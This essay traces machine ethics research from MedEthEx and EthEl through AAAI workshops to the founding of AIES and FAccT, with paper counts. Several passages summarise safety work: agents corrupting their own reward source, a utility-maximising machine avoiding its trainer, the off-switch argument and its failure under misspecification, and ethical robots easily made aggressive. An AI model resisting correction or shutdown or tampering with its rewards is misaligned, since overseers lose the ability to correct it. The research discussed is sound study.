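Inductive logic programming, the method behind MedEthEx, can reach such a rule by starting with a very broad one and narrowing it. Suppose the program starts with "always try again". The ethicist then tells it to accept a religious patient's refusal of an antibiotic but to challenge a panicking patient's refusal of the same drug. The two cases differ only in autonomy, so the program adds autonomy to the rule. In the next case, a confused patient refuses a treatment that would hardly have helped. The ethicist again says to accept, so the program has to add a condition about what is at stake. If no single condition fits every answer, it can add an alternative, so that in the finished rule either harm or a significant lost benefit is enough reason to try again.

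A few training cases were enough partly because the conditions set a minimum. Once the program has learned that some harm justifies another attempt, it can conclude without another example that severe harm does too.

Getting the remaining cases right was also easier than it sounds. Under the finished rule, the doctor should accept the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases, so a program that always output "accept" would be right more than half the time. The cases are also combinations of ratings, not records of real patients, so it would take a trial in a hospital to show whether a doctor who used the program would make better decisions.

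Referees at an applications conference accepted a machine ethics paper that presented a small working program for a familiar profession, but one paper isn't enough to tell how they would have treated others.

### Workshops next to the main programme

Machine ethics and roboethics were more visible at the big conferences' workshops than in their main programmes. ICRA 2005 in Barcelona included a roboethics workshop where participants could spend a day discussing the duties of robot builders, but Prates and colleagues found no title with an ethics word in that year's main programme. Another roboethics workshop was planned for ICRA 2009 in Kobe, where the main programme had two such titles.

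General AI conferences held similar workshops later. One at IJCAI in July 2016 led to the 2017 issue of *Minds and Machines*. IJCAI's main programme has three matches for 2016. That August, researchers working on software agents held a workshop on ethics in the design of intelligent agents at the European AI conference in The Hague. The Andersons had also entered AAAI through a multi-agent workshop, in 2004. AAAI began holding workshops on AI and ethics in 2015.

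These meetings only partly offset the low counts, because most attendees had chosen to spend the day on ethics. A main-track paper could have reached researchers who had not sought out the topic.

### Counts since 2018

Later figures come mainly from the AI Index, a yearly survey of the state of AI by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). For the *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), the Porto Alegre team extended its search to 2019, using the same 28 words. The number of matching titles had grown significantly since 2015, but the average per paper remained low. Adding up the team's earlier figures gives 13 matches at all six conferences in 2015 and 24 in 2017. The report's editors were surprised at how little data on the ethics of AI they could find.

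The same report notes that in 2020 NeurIPS asked authors for the first time to submit a statement of their work's broader impact, a change that a search of paper titles would miss. An author with a faster face recognition method, for example, might have to consider how the police would use it. These statements brought some ethics into ordinary technical papers, but they called for ethical reasoning by researchers, not by machines.

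More recent editions of the AI Index count "responsible AI" papers at AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML, the newer machine learning conference ICLR, and the specialised conferences AIES and FAccT. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 992 accepted papers for 2023 and 1,278 for 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 1,521 for 2025, up from 329 in 2019.

The number of responsible AI papers at these conferences more than quadrupled in six years, but the conferences grew at a similar pace. In 2025 responsible AI made up 8% of the papers at AAAI and NeurIPS, 7.7% at ICML and 7.6% at ICLR. Stanford HAI describes the share at these general conferences as flat since 2019, although AAAI's share was around 13% in 2024.

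Much of the difference between this 8% and the 0.4% for NIPS in 2017 must come from the AI Index's wider definition. Its keywords cover fairness, transparency and safety as well as privacy and security. If the share really has been flat since 2019, a twentyfold rise in interest would have had to happen almost entirely between 2017 and 2019.

Even the wider definition's keywords match only 55% of the papers at AIES and 67% at FAccT, although both conferences are devoted to the ethics and social effects of AI. The true share at the general conferences could therefore be somewhat higher than 8%, though papers there may use more standard technical terms and be easier to find.

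Most machine ethics meetings before 2018 took place in Europe and North America. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, China contributed to 812 responsible AI papers at the six conferences and the United States to 394. The country figures differ more between editions of the Stanford report than the totals do. For 2024, the 2025 edition lists 669 papers for the United States, and the 2026 edition lists 788.

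Neither edition says how many of the papers are about machine ethics. The 2026 edition sorts them into four topics, and a paper can belong to more than one:

| Topic | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | 641 |
| Fairness and bias | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | 405 |
| Privacy and data governance | 248 |

A successor to MedEthEx would not fit neatly under any of these headings. Some of the safety papers are probably close to that kind of work, since training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests is also a way of trying to make a machine behave acceptably. But many other safety papers will be about protecting systems from attack, which has little to do with moral decisions. The 8% is a much better measure of how far ethics in general has entered the main conferences than of what became of the work presented in Arlington.

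## From AAAI workshops to the AI ethics conferences, 2015 to the present

Conference programmes and author lists, unlike keyword counts, can show where machine ethicists later presented their work. AAAI continued to host it after 2005, first in symposia on other subjects and then in a yearly workshop at its main conference. In 2018 AAAI started a conference on AI ethics with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computer science society.

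### AAAI symposia after 2005

AAAI's autumn symposia returned to Arlington in November 2008, and one of the seven was on AI in eldercare. Beal, Bello and colleagues (2009) report in *AAAI 2008 Fall Symposia Reports* that the participants came from eight countries and included engineers, nurses, occupational therapists and philosophers. Much of their work was on sensors and robots, such as smart wheelchairs and a teddy bear companion. Some residents of one home for old people had lived with continuous monitoring for three years.

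Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson presented EthEl, short for "ethical eldercare". It decided when to remind a patient about her medicine and when to contact the doctor, as did the Nao robot they programmed two years later. Unlike MedEthEx, which only gave advice, EthEl acted on its learned principle on its own.

EthEl also accounts for time. Suppose a doctor rates the worst harm from a missed dose at 2 and expects it after ten hours. For every hour that passes, the program adds 0.2 to the harm of staying silent, and it makes a similar calculation for the benefit the patient is losing. A reminder intrudes on her a little, and a message to the doctor intrudes a lot. Following its principle, EthEl therefore stays silent at first, reminds her after some hours, and eventually messages the doctor if she keeps refusing. With a vitamin pill, the numbers may never rise enough to justify telling anyone.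 The steady rise is a simplification, because some missed doses do no harm for a day and then a great deal.

dblp's *AAAI Fall Symposium 2008* lists 24 papers, and EthEl's is the only one with "ethical" in its title. But the eldercare researchers had already shown some interest in ethics. At their 2005 symposium, according to a programme on the website of Northeastern University, Susan Anderson moderated a panel on ethical issues in their technologies. There was another ethics panel in 2008, which Michael Anderson described in Moral Machines' *Machine Ethics Panel at the AAAI 2008 Fall Symposium* (2008). The participants watched the video of the reminder robot and the empty pillbox that the Andersons later used in their anthology. They were a good audience for it, since some of them were building robots for old people and could still change the designs.

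Three other authors from the 2005 machine ethics symposium had several research interests, and that weekend they took part in AAAI symposia on subjects other than machine ethics. Selmer Bringsjord co-chaired one on automated scientific discovery, where Konstantine Arkoudas showed how genetic algorithms could discover a famous equation of Euler's. Paul Bello presented work on models of human thinking.

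In March 2016 AAAI held a symposium on moral machines at Stanford, one of seven covered in *Reports of the AAAI 2016 Spring Symposium Series* (2016). The contents page, AAAI's *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents* (2016), lists 14 papers. Luís Moniz Pereira, who had written for the Andersons' anthology, co-wrote three of them, on guilt, apology and cooperation among artificial agents. In such studies, simulated agents play games against one another over many generations, and strategies that score well become more common. If agents that apologise after a mistake do better, engineers have a practical reason to give machines something like an apology.

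Oliver Bendel wrote about decision trees for simple moral machines. Don Howard and Ioan Muntean wrote about a minimal model of an artificial moral agent. Joanna Bryson contributed "Patiency Is Not a Virtue", a title she had already used in Birmingham in 2012. None of the 18 known authors from the 2005 report wrote for the Stanford symposium.

### The workshops of 2015 to 2017

The first workshop on AI and ethics at AAAI's main conference took place on 25 January 2015 in Austin, Texas. AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* lists 14 papers, and dblp's *AAAI Workshop* names Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, as their editor. Walsh was one of seven editors for the second workshop, in Phoenix in February 2016. He chaired the third, in San Francisco a year later, with an organising committee that included Bryson and Paula Boddington. The 17 workshops of 2017 had between 25 and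 65 participants each, according to Monica Anderson, Barták and colleagues in *Reports of the Workshops of the 31st AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

The table sorts the contributions by their titles. For 2015 and 2016, it covers the published papers. The 2016 papers come from RankDBLP, a copy of dblp's records. For 2017, the table covers the contributed talks in AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* (2017).

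| Workshop | Total | Machine ethics | Safety of advanced AI | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, 2015 | 14 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Phoenix, 2016 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| San Francisco, 2017 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| All three | 35 | 14 | 12 | 9 |

About 40% of the contributions were on machine ethics. A stricter reader might exclude three or four of these, such as an experiment on how people and robots handle ethical conflicts together. The "other" column includes papers on teaching ethics through science fiction and on the future of work.

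Most of the safety researchers were new to machine ethics meetings, but Bill Hibbard had submitted a full paper to one in 2005, which the chairs rejected. In Austin he had a paper about agents that corrupt the source of their own rewards. In Phoenix, David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman presented reinforcement learning, which Hibbard had found missing in 2005, as a framework for ethical decision making.

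The University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* gives a Liverpool speaker's account of the discussions in Austin. Nearly all the talks used the trolley problem, and participants asked what changes when a computer is involved. They asked whether the computer may lie to the person at the switch about who is on the second track, or tell him that he will be a hero if he pulls the lever. They also asked when a person trusts a computer so much that he stops using his own judgement.

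The Liverpool group's own work was on an *ethical layer*, a filter between a robot's plans and its actions. It builds on an experiment by the roboticist Alan Winfield, in which a robot sees a person walking towards a hole. The robot normally avoids collisions, but every option that avoids the person ends with the person in the hole, so the filter removes those options and the robot moves into the person's path. The Liverpool researchers wrote a simple interface for describing ethical priorities and used *model checking*, which examines every state a program can reach, to prove that the filter follows them. The proof doesn't cover the robot's predictions, so a robot that mistakes a shadow for a hole will bump into someone unnecessarily even though the filter is working as proven.

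Many attendees preferred a single utility function, which combines ethical and practical considerations into one number for each option. The machine picks the option with the highest number. This design makes it easier for a machine to learn from examples, as the Andersons' programs do, and its designers don't have to decide which considerations belong in the ethical layer. But a machine that maximises one number may avoid its trainer if the trainer is likely to push it towards options that score lower. Nate Soares and colleagues addressed this problem in their Austin paper on *corrigibility*, the property of letting people correct or switch off a machine.

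Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell's talk in San Francisco, "The Off Switch", was on the same problem. Their idea was to keep the machine uncertain about what its owner wants. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it waits, and the owner switches it off only when the action would be bad, the expected value is

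0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. This works only if the owner judges well and the robot is uncertain in the right way. A robot that is wrongly certain gains nothing by waiting. Ryan Carey made this objection at the first AI ethics conference in 2018, showing that a programmer's error in the robot's model of what humans want can remove its reason to obey.

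The Andersons spoke in Austin, and in San Francisco with Vincent Berenz. In Austin they argued that even basic choices have an ethical side, since a robot that stays on when it could be in sleep mode uses more energy and wears out sooner. They wanted the machine to weigh all its ethically relevant actions against one another, not only the dramatic ones. No other author from the 2005 report contributed to any of the three workshops.

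Safety research also brought funding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016), the afternoon in Phoenix was devoted to projects from a grants programme for AI safety. Most were technical, such as predicting when a neural network will be wrong, but Vincent Conitzer spoke about building ethics into AI and Francesca Rossi about ethical principles in collective decisions. Three of the five members of the new conference's steering committee came from these workshops: Conitzer, Rossi and Sven Koenig, one of the Phoenix editors.

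### How AIES was set up

In 2017, AAAI and ACM announced the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), to be held alongside AAAI's main conference in New Orleans in February 2018. In ACM SIGAI's *New Conference*, the organisers give the growing effects of AI on society as their reason for starting the conference and mention value alignment, biased data, regulation and lost jobs. The first three of the twelve topics in the call were building ethical AI systems, value alignment and moral decision making by machines. The others included law, fairness, control of AI and its effects on work.

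The conference had four programme chairs, one for each main subject: Rossi, of IBM and the University of Padova, for AI; the economist Jason Furman for jobs; Huw Price for philosophy; and Gary Marchant for law. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists six sponsors, including IBM, DeepMind's ethics group and the Future of Life Institute. AIES's *Program Guide* (2019) lists ten, including Google, Facebook and Amazon. Companies whose products the speakers might criticise were thus helping to pay for the meeting, which is a possible conflict of interest, though sponsoring a conference does not mean choosing its papers.

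The organisers took into account that computer scientists and philosophers get credit in different ways. Papers could be six pages long, plus a page of references, and ACM would publish them in its digital library, as a computer scientist would want. Authors could instead choose to publish only a one-page abstract with a link to the full text, so a philosopher could present a paper in New Orleans and still send it to a journal that doesn't take work already in proceedings. Final versions were due a month after the meeting so that authors could use the comments they received. The computing and philosophy conferences had done the same in 2005.

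Submissions closed on 31 October 2017, and authors were due to hear the decisions by 15 December. The programme committee's 44 members included Wendell Wallach, Shannon Vallor, Patrick Lin, Vincent Müller and Boddington, all of whom had organised or spoken at earlier meetings on machine ethics or robot ethics. A separate student programme accepted 20 of 65 applicants and gave them free registration and a travel grant.

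The conference ran from 1 to 3 February 2018 and opened with a public panel on superhuman intelligence, with Wallach and Boddington among the speakers. In the main sessions, four authors spoke for ten minutes each, then answered questions together for twenty. This left little time to explain a proof or an experiment, so the organisers also included the papers in poster sessions.

### What the first meeting was about

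RankDBLP lists 78 items in the 2018 proceedings. Without 19 student abstracts and two invited talks, there are 57 papers. Sorted by title, they divide as follows:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Machines that make moral decisions or learn norms | 12 |
| Close to machine ethics, such as robot rights and corrigibility | 6 |
| Fairness and bias | 11 |
| Other subjects, such as law, privacy and regulation | 28 |

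Twelve of the papers, about a fifth, were on machine ethics in the narrow sense. Including six doubtful ones raises the count to 18, just under a third. Either count is not much lower than the 19 papers in the report of the 2005 symposium, but all of those were on machine ethics.

Price chaired a session called "Machine Ethics", but most of the research on building moral machines was in other sessions. Three of the session's four papers were on the rights of service robots, the moral status of machines and patients' trust in medical AI, and only the fourth, by John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, was clearly about how a machine should make decisions. The more technical work was mainly in the sessions on "value alignment" and "ethical issues and models". Researchers who thought of their subject as value alignment could therefore take part without calling themselves machine ethicists.

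Hooker and Kim used logic to develop a Kantian approach to ethics, as Thomas Powers had tried to do in 2005. They didn't want to base a machine's ethics on moral intuitions. Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad took the opposite approach in the opening invited talk. They had used an online game, the Moral Machine, to ask people what a driverless car should do when someone is bound to die. Three million people in 200 countries and territories had made 40 million decisions. Rahwan and Awad found groups of countries with markedly different preferences and hoped the results would help to find principles acceptable across the world.

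Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki had wanted to use majority opinion in 2005, with far less data. The old objection that a large majority can be wrong still applies, and people who choose to play a game about car crashes may not be typical. Lin raised a different problem in his own invited talk. Most ethical choices by a car are ordinary, such as how much room to leave a cyclist when that means moving closer to a lorry. Several good values conflict in such cases, and there may be no right answer for a survey to find.

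Rachel Freedman, Conitzer and colleagues used the public's preferences to break ties in kidney exchanges. In a kidney exchange, patients whose relatives can't donate to them swap donors with other patients, and a program looks for the set of swaps that gives the most people a kidney. Freedman and colleagues asked members of the public to choose between imaginary patients, estimated how much each feature (such as age) mattered to them, and used these weights to choose between equally good sets. Learning from the public, rather than from ethicists as MedEthEx had, makes the program more democratic but also more likely to repeat common prejudices, for example against people who drink.

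Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield showed that a small change can make an ethical robot competitive or even aggressive. A robot programmed to predict and prevent harm to a person already has most of what it needs to cause that harm. This concern applies less to a rule such as "never exceed this speed", which requires no model of the people nearby.

None of the 18 known contributors to the 2005 symposium report wrote any of the 57 papers. Wallach gave a talk with Marchant, but it was about how to govern AI and isn't listed in the proceedings. The link with the AAAI workshops is much stronger. Seven of the 12 papers on moral machines have at least one author who had contributed to the workshops of 2015 to 2017. These authors include Conitzer, Rossi, Winfield, Benjamin Kuipers and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz. Scheutz had also been at the computing and philosophy conference in Aarhus in 2011.

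### FAccT and the researchers on fairness

A second conference also began in February 2018, in New York. It was first called FAT*, for fairness, accountability and transparency, and later FAccT. It grew out of workshops on fairness in machine learning that started at NIPS in 2014. SoGood 2017's *Related events* lists the 2017 meeting as the fourth. The founders of the workshops came from machine learning, law and the social sciences, and the workshops had no connection with the machine ethics symposia.

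Their main question was how automated decisions treat different groups of people. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups. In one group 800 people would repay, and in the other 500 would, perhaps because they have lower wages. A program that predicts perfectly would approve 80% of the first group and 50% of the second. To approve both groups at the same rate, the bank would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who wouldn't. A fairness researcher can define standards such as accurate prediction and equal approval rates exactly, prove when they conflict, and design a program that meets one of them.

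The program doesn't weigh moral considerations. People choose the standard and engineers build it in, which in James Moor's terms makes the program at most an implicit ethical agent. Someone who wanted machines to reason about duties would have found little to build on at these workshops. Fairness researchers faced urgent problems with software that banks, courts and employers were already using, and a program that reasons about a patient's refusal of treatment would not have helped them.

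Even at AIES, where both groups presented, they hardly overlapped. The 12 papers on moral machines have 47 authors and the 11 on fairness have 38, but only Rossi and Nicholas Mattei appear on both lists. It isn't surprising, then, that few machine ethicists went to a separate conference on fairness.

### The *Proceedings of the IEEE*, 2019

In 2019 the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal, published a special issue on machine ethics that again brought together many of the researchers who had built ethical robots. In their introduction, *Machine Ethics: The Design and Governance of Ethical AI and Autonomous Systems*, the guest editors, Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019), call machine ethics "the smaller branch" of AI ethics. They describe the ethics of the people who develop and use the systems as by far the larger branch. They add that AI ethics as a whole had grown from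 a niche concern into an international debate, with seven sets of ethical principles in 2017 alone.

They knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots:

- The Andersons' GenEth, which learns ethical principles from cases.
- Robots by Winfield and Vanderelst, loosely based on Isaac Asimov's laws, that act to keep a person from harm.
- Bringsjord's robot guarding a prisoner of war, which has to choose between hitting back and holding off when the prisoner attacks.
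- A robot by Gordon Briggs and Scheutz that refuses an instruction if carrying it out would damage the robot.
- A robot by Jaeeun Shim, Ronald Arkin and Michael Pettinati that watches a patient and a health adviser, and speaks up if, for example, the patient starts shouting or once had a bad reaction to the medicine.

All five worked only in laboratories and had very limited ethics. Winfield and colleagues call GenEth top-down because it is trained on cases, and the four robots with built-in rules bottom-up. Wallach, Colin Allen and Iva Smit use the terms the other way round. This minor slip suggests that the early vocabulary had not become entirely standard, even among specialists.

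Some critics had said that these robots were merely "safety plus", meaning ordinary safe machines with a few more precautions. Winfield and colleagues reply with the example of a child who is about to walk into a hole while looking at her phone. A passer-by who stops her keeps her safe, but also does something good. They argue that the intention behind the act makes it ethical, and that although a robot has no intentions, its designers do. This argument is too broad, because it would also make a railing around the hole an ethical machine if the council worker who installed it had good intentions.

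They have a better answer in a moral philosopher's comment on Winfield's robots. Almost every moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so a robot that predicts and prevents harm can take account of at least one kind of moral consideration, even if it can't choose the right action overall. The robot also differs from the railing because it makes predictions.

The Andersons had tested GenEth with what they called an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists said what they would do in cases from several fields, and their agreement with the program ranged from 75% to 100%. Agreement was lowest on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the problem MedEthEx had dealt with in 2005. The test avoids one weakness of Allen's Moral Turing Test, because the program doesn't have to behave like an ordinary person. But with five judges, one dissenter lowers the agreement on a case by 20 percentage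 points, and another panel might have disagreed on different cases.

The issue also included *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), which appeared online first. In it, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz describe how a simulated robot and a real one choose their actions in eldercare. They had presented an earlier stage of this work at the AAAI workshop in San Francisco. The work continued the EthEl project, which they had taken to the eldercare symposium ten years before, and they published it in an engineering journal rather than at AIES.

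### Did machine ethics move or was it absorbed?

One reading of this history is that machine ethics moved from small symposia to a proper conference. The organisers of AIES put it at the top of their call for papers and named a session after it. Unlike the symposia, the conference met every year and had refereed proceedings from a major publisher. On this reading, the low share of machine ethics papers matters little, because the researchers now had an audience of lawyers, economists and engineers as well as one another.

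On the other reading, a larger field grew up around machine ethics and absorbed it. The share of papers on machine ethics supports this, falling from all 19 in 2005 to 14 of 35 at the AAAI workshops and 12 of 57 at the first AIES. The number of such papers at a single meeting did not grow, while the number on other subjects grew quickly. Most of the new work was about what people should do with AI, as roboethics and computer ethics had been.

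The evidence on authors fits absorption better if one starts in 2005 and migration better if one starts in 2015. None of the contributors to the 2005 report appears in the first AIES proceedings, though some would have retired or changed subject in the thirteen years between. The people from the AAAI workshops moved to AIES and helped to run it. They were mostly computer scientists and roboticists, so the machine ethics work that moved was largely technical. Philosophers who asked whether a machine could be a moral agent still had AISB, which held a symposium on that question in Liverpool two months after the first AIES conference.

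Absorption therefore seems the better description of what happened to machine ethics as a separate subject, though much of the research continued. In 2005, researchers had to explain to colleagues why a machine would need ethics at all. By 2018 nobody at AIES needed persuading, but papers on moral reasoning had to compete for attention with papers on biased software that was already affecting people's lives.

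These counts cover only the first AIES, and sorting papers by title is imprecise. Both conferences have continued, and in 2025 FAccT met in Athens and AIES in Madrid. Machine ethics made up a fifth of the AIES programme in 2018. Stanford's AI Index doesn't count machine ethics papers separately, so someone would have to read the later proceedings paper by paper to find out whether that share has changed.
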